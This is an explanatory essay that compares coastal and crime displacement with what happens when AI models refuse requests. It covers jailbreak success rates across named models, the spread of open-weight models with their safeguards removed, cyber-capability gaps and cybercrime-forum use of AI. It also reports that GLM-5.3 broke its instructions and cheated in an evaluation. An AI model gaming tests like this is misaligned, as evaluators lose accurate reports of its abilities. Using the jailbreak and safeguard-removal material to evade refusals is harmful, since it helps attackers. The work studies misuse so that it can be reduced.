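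Hard structures appear to harm neighbouring coast more than beach nourishment does. Ells and Murray (2012), in *Long-term, non-local coastline responses to local shoreline stabilization*, compared the two on a similar coast. Both altered erosion tens of kilometres away and had slight effects at the next cape, about 100 kilometres away. The hard structures generally increased erosion downdrift, whereas nourishment could increase or reduce it depending on the shape of the coast.

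These long-range effects are predictions, and would be very hard to distinguish from natural change on a real shore. Some models also predict much smaller effects. Barkwith, Hurst and colleagues (2014), in *Coastal vulnerability of a pinned, soft-cliff coastline, II*, simulated 90 years at Holderness with and without its seawalls. Walls several kilometres apart affected each other when the wave climate changed. But under present waves, total erosion away from the defences looked much the same with or without the walls.

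When a neighbouring town gains from added sand, it has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. *Beachfront nourishment decisions* (2013), a news report on another modelling study, calls this a "sucker-free rider" problem and says it can lead to large inequalities in property values, especially as sand becomes more expensive. *From Coastal Retreat to Seaward Growth* models two neighbouring towns and finds that coordination helped most when one was much richer than the other. Acting alone, the poorer town risked adding sand more often than a joint plan would have required. It could lose its beachfront homes if sea-level rise and higher prices made sand unaffordable.

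The shoreline can also become hard to predict when towns make decisions separately. In *Emergent behavior in a coupled economic and coastline model for beach nourishment*, Lazarus, McNamara and colleagues (2011) simulated towns that timed their nourishment projects by watching only their own beaches. When the sea rose faster, schedules that had worked well broke down and the shoreline began to change chaotically.

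### Remedies, and who pays for them

Westhampton shows why engineers recommend filling groynes with imported sand at the start. Nersesian and colleagues advise against starting a groyne project if there is doubt about finishing it promptly, and recommend making the last groynes progressively shorter so that the field blends into the open shore. Engineers eventually did much of this, placing sand and building dunes west of the field from 1996 and shortening its western end. More sand is to be added until 2027. But a barrier is hard to change once people rely on it. Officials of the village behind the groynes opposed a proposal to shorten them, according to 27east's *Westhampton Beach Officials Oppose Suggested Shortening Of Rock Jetties*.

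Where a barrier has to stay, engineers can carry sand past it. At Ocean City, a one-off delivery of 1.4 million cubic metres reached Assateague by 2002, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Sediment in Motion at Ocean City*. Since 2004, dredgers have moved about 115,000 cubic metres a year, by ERDC's figures, taking sand from the inlet, its channels and the shoal every spring and autumn. Rosati and Ebersole's estimates imply that the island had been losing about 160,000 cubic metres a year more than before the inlet opened. If that rate has continued, the dredgers replace roughly 70 per cent of that extra loss. The dredging does not reverse earlier changes to the island, whose north end has already moved nearly 700 metres landward.

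Nourishment adds sand instead of taking it from a neighbour, but the cost recurs. A plan for part of Dare County, North Carolina, called for 2.17 million cubic metres of sand every three years along 23.7 kilometres of beach. Slott gives average local prices of about $4.60 per cubic metre, plus $1.26 million per project for bringing in equipment and other preparation. At those prices, each round would cost about $11 million, or roughly $160 per metre of beach per year, on top of the initial construction.

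Rock groynes appear cheaper than placing sand just offshore every five years. Williams and colleagues cite costs over 50 years of €50 to €100 per metre per year for groynes and €100 to €200 for the sand. These figures cover construction and maintenance but not any land the neighbours lose, so groynes may save one town money but cost more for the coast as a whole.

A 1986 US federal law set the national government's share of the cost of approved nourishment projects at 65 per cent, and its renewal in 1999 cut that share to 50 per cent. At the lower share, state and local governments in the Dare County example would pay nearly $1.9 million a year. This cost-sharing rule does not make a town pay for erosion that its groynes cause next door. Neighbours seeking compensation may have to prove in court how much of their loss the groynes caused, which even specialists can estimate only roughly. Brown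 and colleagues expect more such cases as monitoring improves.

Some governments, including North Carolina's, limit hard coastal defences, partly to protect neighbouring property and public use of the beach. This policy also has drawbacks. North Carolina DEQ's science panel notes that the recent loss of 32 oceanfront homes in Dare County has renewed questions about alternatives to beach nourishment.

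Coastal managers plan by littoral cell to try to settle these conflicts before anyone builds. The idea dates back to at least 1911, when a British royal commission observed that small, isolated defences failed where larger schemes would have worked better. Britain's Shoreline Management Plans now cover up to 100 years and specify whether to advance the line of defence, hold it, retreat in a managed way or leave the coast alone. *Challenges and lessons learned from global coastal erosion protection strategies* (Angnuureng, Charuka and colleagues, 2025) reports that other countries treat these plans as a model, though they have no statutory force. ERDC (2016) describes work in Maryland to combine the sediment budgets of Ocean City and Assateague with that of the neighbouring coast, so that engineers can see how projects affect one another.

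Retreat lets cliffs supply sand to other beaches again, but it can be abrupt. At Happisburgh in Norfolk, the authorities partly removed 900 metres of failing timber defences after 1991 and left those on either side in place. The cliff, which had retreated about a metre a year before anyone defended it, lost 100 metres in 14 years. Three decades of postponed erosion would explain only about 30 metres of that. Much of the rest probably occurred because sand was scarce along this heavily defended coast, which had left the beach too thin to protect the cliff.

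## When people rather than sand are blocked, how much of the harm moves?

When a groyne traps sand, the beaches downdrift lose that sand, but blocking a crime doesn't always move it elsewhere. A burglar who finds new locks on a house can break into another one or go home. Criminologists have studied this choice for decades, and their work is the closest available evidence on what people do when they are blocked. Most of it suggests that some crime moves, but usually less than the protection prevented. The exceptions matter for AI because they tend to occur where offenders have a close substitute.

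Few researchers now accept criminology's "hydraulic" view, that crime behaves like sand, as a general rule. On this view, a society contains a fixed amount of crime, set by people's dispositions, and suppressing it in one place only moves it to another.

### Six ways for crime to move

Displacement can take six forms. The table gives an example of each for a burglar and a possible equivalent for someone whose request an AI model refuses.

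| What changes | A burglar | Someone an AI model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Goes to another district | Looks for victims in another country |
| Time | Waits until the patrols end | Waits for a new jailbreak |
| Target | Picks a house without an alarm | Picks victims who are easier to fool |
| Method | Forces a window instead of the door | Uses another model or does the work by hand |
| Offence | Turns to shoplifting | Turns from hacking to simple fraud |
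| Offender | Goes to prison, and another burglar robs the same houses | Loses the account, and another group runs the same scheme |

In these terms, switching to a less-guarded model is mainly a change of method rather than place, because the model is the tool and the victim may be the same person as before. Most research on displacement measures changes of place, usually over a few streets, so criminologists know less about the form that matters most for AI.

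Barr and Pease (1990) call displacement benign when the new crimes are less serious, as when burglars turn to shoplifting, and malign when the outcome is worse than before.

### Why theory predicts that only some of it moves

In rational-choice theory, offenders weigh the reward of a crime against the effort and the risk, even if hastily and with poor information. They presumably start with whatever looks best. Blocking that option leaves them with their second choice, which some will decide is not worth the trouble.

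Suppose a burglary on a familiar street is worth £200 to one burglar and £100 to another, after allowing for effort and risk. New locks make that street too difficult, and a burglary on the next street is worth £150 less to each of them because of the extra travel and risk. The first burglar still gains £50 by moving. The second would lose £50, so he stops. All the crime moves only if the alternative is almost as good as the original, or if the offenders gain so much that the extra effort and risk don't deter them. The cybercrime forum users who put up with slow, weak offline models were apparently willing to accept a similar loss.

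Unfamiliar places make moving harder still. Offenders know the streets around their homes and workplaces, and are less sure of the rewards and risks further away. When Bennett and Wright (1984) interviewed burglars, 43 per cent said they would look for another opportunity if something prevented an offence. Some of the others took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. But they may have tried again the next day, so this is weaker evidence of prevention than it seems.

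Protection can even reduce crime beyond the place that received it, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. Clarke and Weisburd (1994) gave two possible reasons. Offenders may overestimate how far the protection reaches and avoid nearby streets as well, or they may find that the remaining targets demand too much effort for too little reward. Coastal erosion has no equivalent of the first effect, which depends on offenders' mistaken beliefs.

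The criminologist Nick Tilley uses a thought experiment to argue against the hydraulic view. If every lock, alarm and guard disappeared tomorrow, crime would surely rise, so security must prevent some of it. The argument is sound for security as a whole, but adding a lock to one house could still send a burglar next door, and one company's refusal filter is more like that added lock.

### What the crime studies found

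Guerette and Bowers (2009) is the review researchers cite most often against the hydraulic view. It covers more than 200 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means changing the setting of a crime, for instance with better locks or lighting. Of these, 102 contained some evidence on displacement or diffusion, giving 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of the observations and diffusion of benefits in 27 per cent.

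The first figure is the share of observations with any sign of movement, not the share of crime that moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which hosts the evaluations, says that two reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and it advises readers to treat the results as a general guide. Only 13 of the studies had enough data for Guerette and Bowers to calculate how much crime moved. In those studies, displacement was on average smaller than the reduction in the protected area.

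Unlike most of these evaluators, Weisburd and colleagues (2006) designed their study to look for displacement. They followed police crackdowns on drug dealing and prostitution in Jersey City, New Jersey, and found that nearby areas tended to improve along with the targeted ones. When they asked offenders why they had not moved, one reason was the danger of working in an area that other offenders controlled. In an earlier study of a London park, prostitutes said they had stopped working after a crackdown because the next suitable area was too far away. Neither obstacle matters much online, where people can download a model without entering a rival's territory and switch providers without travelling.

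A randomised trial in Philadelphia gives a firmer estimate. *A location discrete choice model of crime* summarises the trial, in which extra policing at 60 hot spots of violent crime reduced violence by 23 per cent over 12 weeks relative to untreated sites. After subtracting the crime that moved, the researchers estimated that the policing prevented 53 violent crimes.

Later reviews mostly agree. Telep and colleagues (2014) combined 20 studies of larger areas and found no significant displacement or diffusion overall. In *Crime, place, policy, and politics*, Abt, Wilson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 17 systematic reviews of strategies that focus on particular places and concluded that these strategies do not substantially displace crime to nearby areas.

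The reviews' agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than their number suggests, because several of them draw on the same studies. Measurements of displacement are also scarce. *Problem‐oriented policing for reducing crime and disorder*, a review of policing aimed at the causes of specific local problems, had usable displacement data from only eight studies. Forms of displacement other than a change of place get little attention. In the 102 evaluations that Guerette and Bowers examined, 14 per cent of the observations concerned a change of target, and only 5 per cent of the studies considered a change of time.

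### Measuring how much moved

The usual measure of displacement is the weighted displacement quotient, which Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced. It needs crime counts before and after the intervention from three areas: the protected area A, a nearby area B to which crime might move, and a control area C that neither the protection nor the displacement should affect. With 0 for before and 1 for after, the formula is

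WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

Dividing by C removes changes that would have happened anyway. The numerator is then the change in the nearby area, and the denominator is the change in the protected area.

Suppose that crimes in A fall from 100 to 60, those in B rise from 50 to 60, and those in C stay at 200. The numerator is 60/200 − 50/200 = 0.05, and the denominator is 60/200 − 100/200 = −0.2. The quotient is −0.25, so a quarter of the reduction moved to B. Area A had 40 fewer crimes and B had 10 more, for a net reduction of 30.

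As long as crime fell in A relative to C, a quotient of zero means that no crime moved to the nearby area, and −1 means that all of the prevented crime moved there. Below −1, the nearby area gained more crimes than the protected area lost. A positive quotient indicates diffusion of benefits.

The answer depends heavily on the control area. Here are the same counts for A and B with three different trends in C:

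| Crimes in the control area | Quotient | Share of the reduction that moved |
|---|---|---|
| Fall from 200 to 160 | −1 | All of it |
| Stay at 200 | −0.25 | A quarter |
| Rise from 200 to 240 | 0 | None |

If crime was falling by a fifth everywhere, B should have dropped to 40, so its 60 crimes include 20 extra. But if crime was rising by a fifth everywhere, B would have reached 60 without any displacement. Brown and colleagues faced the same problem on the Holderness cliffs. This problem would be harder still for AI, because almost anyone one model refuses can reach the others, which makes it difficult to think of a control group.

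The ten extra crimes in B could also be due to chance. When crimes occur independently, two counts of around 50 typically differ by about seven to ten even if nothing has changed.

A more serious weakness is that harm may move somewhere nobody measures. If another ten crimes moved from A to a fourth area, half of the reduction would have moved, but the quotient would still be −0.25. Enlarging B to include them can make them harder to detect, because ten extra crimes stand out in a district that normally has 50 but not in a city that has 5,000. The quotient also counts a stolen bicycle and an armed robbery as one crime each unless the researcher weights them by seriousness, and it misses offenders who switch to a type of crime outside the count.

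### Visible guards and hidden trackers

Bank robbery in Italy is a clear exception to the reassuring reviews. *The Race Between Deterrence and Displacement* (Maheshri and Mastrobuoni, 2021) used a decade of records showing when and where every bank robbery happened and when banks hired guards. Hiring a guard lowered a bank's chance of being robbed by 35 to 40 per cent, but more than half of the robberies avoided there moved to nearby banks without guards. If a bank would otherwise have had 100 robberies, a guard would spare it 35 to 40, but the total across all banks would fall by fewer than 20.

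Bank robbers probably move more readily than the average offender because the reward is large, one branch is much like another, and they can see which branches have guards. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni suggest that society could gain from requiring guards in dense urban markets and restricting them in sparse rural ones.

A visible lock may send a thief to the neighbour's car, but a protection that thieves cannot see should not, because they cannot tell which cars to avoid. Ayres and Levitt (1998) tested this in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets the police find a car after a theft. Because LoJack leaves no outward sign, it makes every car in the area riskier to steal.

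Car theft fell sharply where LoJack became available, and rates of other crimes hardly changed, so thieves did not seem to be switching offences. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports total falls since LoJack arrived of 50 per cent in Boston, 35 per cent in Newark and almost 20 per cent in Los Angeles, though other causes may have contributed. Ayres and Levitt estimated that in high-crime areas each additional unit brought society fifteen times what it cost. Buyers received less than a tenth of the benefit, so they had little reason to buy as many units as would have been best for everyone.

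Only about 2 per cent of cars had the device, but a model in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008) helps to explain how so few could have this effect. Thieves sell to chop shops, which strip stolen cars for parts, and any car with a tracker might lead the police there. The risk from each theft is small, but at that 2 per cent rate, a shop that handles 100 stolen cars has an 87 per cent chance of receiving at least one with a tracker (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

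Gonzalez-Navarro found that the same device had the opposite effect on other people's cars in Mexico. Ford had exclusive use of LoJack there. From 2002 it fitted the device to all new cars of certain models in four states, and its dealers advertised which models had it. Thefts of those models fell by about 55 per cent, but thefts of unprotected cars in neighbouring states replaced most of them. The increase was especially large for the same Ford models, which dealers there sold without the device.

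Other cars in the protected states saw no significant change. Had Gonzalez-Navarro looked for displacement only there, he would have missed it.

A refusal is like a visible lock because the user learns at once that the model will not help and can try another. Monitoring is more like a hidden tracker when users can't tell whether they are being watched. But that uncertainty has to cover every model a person might use. Someone who runs a downloaded model knows that no developer is watching, just as a car thief in Mexico could know that a Ford in the next state had no LoJack.

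### An online market that recovered in six weeks

Distance and territory hold back many street offenders but matter little to someone buying a crime online. Booters are websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website or a home connection offline by flooding it with traffic. Prices start at a few dollars a month, and customers need almost no skill.

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 of the 48 returned under new domains, half of them within 19 hours. A second wave in May 2023 hit 11 booters, and all of them came back.

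The first wave of takedowns hurt the seized businesses more than it reduced attacks. The replacement sites drew 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the originals, and 23 booters never returned. The number of attacks worldwide fell by only 20 to 40 per cent and recovered within about six weeks. The second wave had no clear effect on attacks. Part of the fall after the first wave may have been seasonal, because two of the four sets of attack data also show a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown.

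Much of the recovery came from small new booters, while the two largest, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves. Vu and colleagues could not tell how many of the old customers had moved to other booters and how many had been replaced by new ones. About a quarter of the internet addresses that reached the seized sites visited more than one of them, which suggests that many customers already knew of alternatives. The share that visited more than one booter may be higher, because the visit logs did not cover booters that the police had left alone.

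An earlier takedown, of 15 booter domains in December 2018, had a similar result. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) reports that many alternatives stayed online, and that one seized booter's new domain was among the world's million most popular within three days. Someone had registered it six months earlier and kept it in reserve.

Blocking is less likely to reduce harm in the case of booters, because users can switch to one that is nearly as good for a few dollars. Booters are also a rare case in which researchers could measure both the total harm and the traffic to the blocked sites, and the two measures differed greatly. An AI company that counts only the harmful requests to its own model is measuring the equivalent of that traffic.

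Measures aimed at the customers had mixed results. Between December 2017 and June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search adverts warning people that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while those on other countries kept rising, but the effect faded soon after the adverts ended. Around the 2022 takedown, the agency also set up fake booters so that customers could no longer be sure which sites belonged to the police, much as car thieves can't be sure which cars have LoJack. The fake sites received about 7,000 visits in two months but were mostly inactive after a week or so. Still, forum users began to warn one another about them, and talk of arrest was more common than five years earlier.

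## What decides whether a refused request succeeds on another AI model?

Booter customers could replace a seized website with a similar one for a few dollars. People whose requests an AI model refuses also have alternatives, but they differ more in price and quality. The table lists the main options for someone who wants help breaking into company networks and has just been refused. The costs are rough judgements, since nobody appears to have measured them side by side.

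| Option | Skill | Money | Time | Risk of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | None | None | None | Low, though the provider may keep the request |
| Try again on the same model | Low on weak filters, high on strong ones | Low | Minutes to weeks | Rises with each request the provider flags |
| Use another hosted model | Low | Free or a small fee | Minutes | Depends on whether that provider monitors use |
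| Buy resold access | Low | A fee, with a risk of fraud | Hours | The seller and the provider may both see the requests |
| Run an open-weight model | Moderate to high | Little for small models, much more for the best | Hours to days | No developer watches, but a rented server leaves records |
| Work without AI | As much as the crime requires | Possibly wages for helpers | Usually the longest | No AI company sees it, but helpers may talk |

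Another hosted model is usually the easiest alternative, because it may take no more than a second account, but it helps only if that model is less guarded than the first. Buying access through someone else's account may get a person past a ban or an identity check, but the model is the same and its refusal filter normally still applies. People can also divide a harmful task between models, as Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024).

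### A simple model of the harm prevented

How much a refusal achieves depends on how many people carry on elsewhere and how much harm they do there. The following formula is this reference's own simplification, not an established result:

share of harm prevented = 1 − d × k

d is the share of blocked attempts that people then make elsewhere, and k is the harm a moved attempt does relative to the harm it would have done on the first model. An attempt means a whole project, such as a fraud or a break-in, not a single request. "Elsewhere" includes working without AI.

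Suppose people make 60 per cent of the blocked attempts elsewhere (d = 0.6). If those attempts do half as much harm as they would have on the first model (k = 0.5), the refusal prevents 70 per cent of the harm. If the alternative is nearly as good (k = 0.9), the refusal prevents 46 per cent, even though the same share of attempts moves. With d = 0.9 and k = 1.2, the product is 1.08, so the refusal leads to 8 per cent more harm than compliance would have.

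The product d × k is the criminologists' weighted displacement quotient, measured in harm instead of crimes and with its sign reversed. A refusal does more harm than good once k exceeds 1/d. That threshold is about 1.1 when 90 per cent of attempts move and 3.3 when 30 per cent do.

d and k tend to rise together, because more people move to a less-guarded model when it improves. If k rose from 0.5 to 0.9 and d rose from 0.6 to 0.8 as a result, the share of harm prevented would fall from 70 to 28 per cent. The rise in k alone would have lowered it only to 46 per cent.

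Averages can also mislead. For example, a filter might block 90 beginners, who would each have caused $1,000 of damage, and ten skilled attackers, who would each have caused $50,000. If the beginners give up and the skilled attackers move to another model, where they do 90 per cent of the damage they would have done, the filter stops nine in ten people but prevents only 24 per cent of the harm. The formula gives the right answer only if d is the share of the expected harm that moves (85 per cent here), not the share of the people. Rational-choice theory suggests that the people who would cause the most harm are often the ones who move.

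k can exceed 1 because a hosted model without a refusal filter may still have monitoring and bans, while a downloaded model has neither. Suppose the first provider, with no filter, would have banned a fraudster after he took $1,000 from each of five victims. On a downloaded model he takes only $500 from each victim, but nobody bans him and he reaches 12. The total loss is $6,000 instead of $5,000, so k is 6,000/5,000, or 1.2. The downloaded model gives him this advantage only if the first provider's monitoring would have caught him.

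### How unevenly companies guard their models

In the summer of 2026, Timm and colleagues at the safety research group FAR.AI tested hosted models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. They tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 that an expert assembled. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75 per cent of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

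| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The cost of defeating the safeguards varied by more than a hundredfold between models, counting lower bounds for the two that never failed. Those two may still have weaknesses, because the tests left out jailbreaks that adapt to the model's answers. The ranking may also soon be out of date. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal biological weapons jailbreaks found by the expert fell from ten to none, but the total found by random search rose.

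The comparison suggests that d could be high for a determined person whose request the best-guarded models refuse. But the tests measured only whether the models answered, so they don't show whether the companies would have noticed and banned the user afterwards.

Open-weight models also differ in what they refuse before anyone tampers with them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a leading model from the Chinese company Z.ai and reported the results in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when the testers used a public jailbreak. It refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the US models did, though the testers did not check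 whether the answers were correct.

Z.ai said the next version, GLM-5.3, which it released in August 2026, had stronger protection. Baptista and Chen report that the company added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

Anthropic's researchers tested GLM-5.3 that September and reported that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it competes with Z.ai, but the result fits what CAISI found for the previous version. Users can also modify GLM-5.3, as they can the 21 models in the University of Waterloo's tests.

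### The supply of models with safeguards removed

Few refused users would have to remove a model's safeguards themselves. On Hugging Face, a public website for sharing AI models, some developers upload versions they have altered to stop them refusing requests, called "abliterated" models. According to WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, the site listed over 6,000 of them in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. The station also reports that altering models this way had become much easier in the preceding months.

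Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 altered models for July. That count includes several labels besides "abliterated", so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure growth over those two months. Neither figure measures misuse. Many altered models are probably small, out of date or near-copies of one another, and some users want them for lawful work. Having one good altered model matters more to a refused user than how many exist.

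By the autumn there were altered versions of strong models as well. One uploader claims that an edited GLM-5.3 refuses only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Vonk's *Open weights, no brakes* (2026) puts the cost of removing that model's safeguards at about $1,200, which is a lot for a curious teenager but little for a criminal group. If a thousand people download the result, the cost works out to $1.20 each.

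Hugging Face forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a model without refusals is not necessarily designed for either. In early October the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found in November that others with similar descriptions were still available.

Hardware is a larger obstacle than finding a copy of the model. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre processors that few individuals could afford. But Gizmodo reports that a Palo Alto start-up called Abliteration sells hosted access to a model built on GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards. Its customers need neither the hardware nor the skill to run the model, but they have to trust the company with their requests.

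### How far open-weight models trail

The capability gap is how far less-guarded models trail the best guarded ones, measured in performance or in months. It is the best available evidence for k, though most of the careful measurements concern cyberattacks.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published its first public estimate of how far leading open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

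Part of the estimate comes from 70 short tasks, from some that a data analyst might manage to others that need more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

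AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading models for cyberattacks. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also lack active defenders, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

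The open-weight models were cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker could therefore make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus 4.5, which could raise k for crimes that need only one success in many attempts. But these figures use the developers' advertised prices for hosted access, and running a private copy may cost more.

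The gap depends on the task. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about four months behind on cyber skills and six months behind overall. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners, scored 93. On a test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 80. A person who switches models may therefore lose very little if they want an explanation, but may lose a great deal if they need a long piece of technical work.

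Two later models narrowed the gap in cyber skills. The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in July, and Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September. The table uses figures from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and from Vonk's summary of the Anthropic tests.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model | Ratio |
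|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in the 32-step network attack | Kimi K3: 17 | Leading US models: 28.5 | 0.60 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | Kimi K3: 1 | Two best models: 6 and 7 | About 0.15 |
| Exploits giving full control, from 41 browser flaws | Kimi K3: 0 | Leading models: 20 on average | 0 |
| Complete browser exploits in 410 attempts | GLM-5.3: 50 | Mythos Preview: 56 | 0.89 |
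| Full hijacks in 100 tasks on open-source software | GLM-5.3: 4 | Mythos Preview: 6 | 0.67 |

The US models had their outer safeguards switched off in the joint tests. That is the right comparison for k, because k concerns what the first model would have done if it had complied.

Kimi K3 got 60 per cent as far as the leading models on average, but it finished the attack far less often and never built an exploit that gave full control. If a partial attack is worthless to the criminal, how often a model finishes the attack or gains full control is more relevant than its average progress.

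AISI warned in July that its results did not show whether open-weight models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview made in April. By September, GLM-5.3 had nearly matched that jump on the browser test. CAISI's assessment that month called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano and colleagues. But Mythos Preview was five months old by then. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 still trailed the newer Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Z.ai's own tests of exploit building. The ratio of 0.89 is therefore probably too high for the best closed models of September.

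Test scores can also overstate a model's ability. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multistage attacks, but in a separate evaluation the model broke its instructions and cheated to reach correct answers.

### From a gap in months to a value for k

A ratio of test scores is not the same as k, because an attacker can repeat a failed attempt, and a break-in may earn nothing if the attacker can't sell the stolen data or collect a ransom. Repetition tends to narrow the difference between models. If every attempt were independent, ten tries at GLM-5.3's rate would give a 73 per cent chance of at least one browser exploit, compared with 77 per cent at Mythos Preview's rate. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model may fail on some flaws every time.

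A gap of a few months between open-weight and closed models can mean almost any value of k, depending on what the crime requires. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail by about 4.4 months in the length of the tasks they can handle, measured by how long a person would need. Either kind could do jobs of under eight hours, but only closed models could do jobs of eight to 12 hours. Writing a convincing scam email takes a person well under eight hours, so k for that part of a fraud is probably close to 1. For an attack that only the best closed models can carry out, k is close to 0 until an open-weight model catches up.

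For the hardest tasks, then, a refusal may mostly delay attackers. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders can use the strongest closed models before attackers have anything similar without safeguards. Anthropic's partners used early access to Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. If the makers fix those flaws and users install the updates, an attacker who has to wait for an open-weight model will find fewer easy targets. The delay would then lower k even after open-weight models had caught up with closed ones.

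Open-weight models may catch up with closed ones quickly. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. These figures cover general ability, so the gap for cyberattacks could be wider or narrower.

There is little evidence yet on how the narrower gap has affected victims. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whose argument Blanco summarises in *GLM-5.3* (2026), says that more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights became public, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against a very high k, but a month is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool or for investigators to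 trace an attack. Victims also rarely learn which model an attacker used.

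## Have cybercriminals moved to less-guarded models?

Some have, but many still use ChatGPT, Claude and other mainstream models. They ask for help that no filter would block, reword requests that a filter does block, or work through somebody else's account. Nobody appears to have followed a group of refused users to see where they went, so the evidence comes from forum posts, security companies and the AI companies' own investigations.

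### What people write on cybercrime forums

The largest study is by Hughes and colleagues, who used CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They searched it for AI-related words and kept 97,895 discussion threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025. Two of the researchers closely read about 3,200 of these. They chose 600 at random across forums, dates and topics, and used an AI classifier to pick the rest from threads that seemed to be about "vibe coding", or having AI write software from plain-language instructions. The team later added threads up to July 2026 and read 575 of them.

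In 2023, forum users were excited about "dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as unrestricted and often as specially trained for crime. Most posts about these products asked for free access or speculated about what they might do. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that anyone was using them successfully. People who claimed to have built one well-known product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT", and that anyone could get the same results with a common jailbreak. Interest declined from early 2024, and most discussion turned to jailbreaking mainstream models.

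At that stage, attention was moving towards the guarded models. The complaints about scarce jailbreaks and the turn to slower, weaker offline models came after late 2024. By then, a working jailbreak usually lasted a few days or a week. Many users said DeepSeek was less guarded than the American models.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that refusals make it harder for novices to use AI for crime on a large scale, even when a single user can get round them fairly easily. Suppose a jailbreak takes two days to find and works for five. Someone with one question loses two days once, but a fraudster who needs thousands of answers every week has to stop for two days in every seven or pay somebody to keep looking for new jailbreaks. The researchers are generally sceptical of the AI industry and call this finding possibly counter-intuitive for a critical paper, so they probably did not set out to praise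 its filters.

Most of the use they saw needed no jailbreak. Forum users wanted help with ordinary programming, websites, marketing images and blog posts. For malware and other specialised tools, users still relied mainly on ready-made scripts, which are cheap or free on the forums. A beginner refused by a chatbot may therefore go back to an old script instead of trying another model. In that case the refusal prevents little harm, though the chatbot's help would also have added little.

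Use of mainstream models grew in 2026. From January, forum users adopted Claude widely for coding, though beginners complained that they still needed expertise to get anything useful from it. Jailbreaks became more elaborate, and one user described a method that combined models from two companies. ChatGPT was mentioned in more threads on average than any other product, and mentions of Claude rose rapidly in early 2026. WormGPT, the best-known dark AI product, was always mentioned in fewer than 25 threads at a time.

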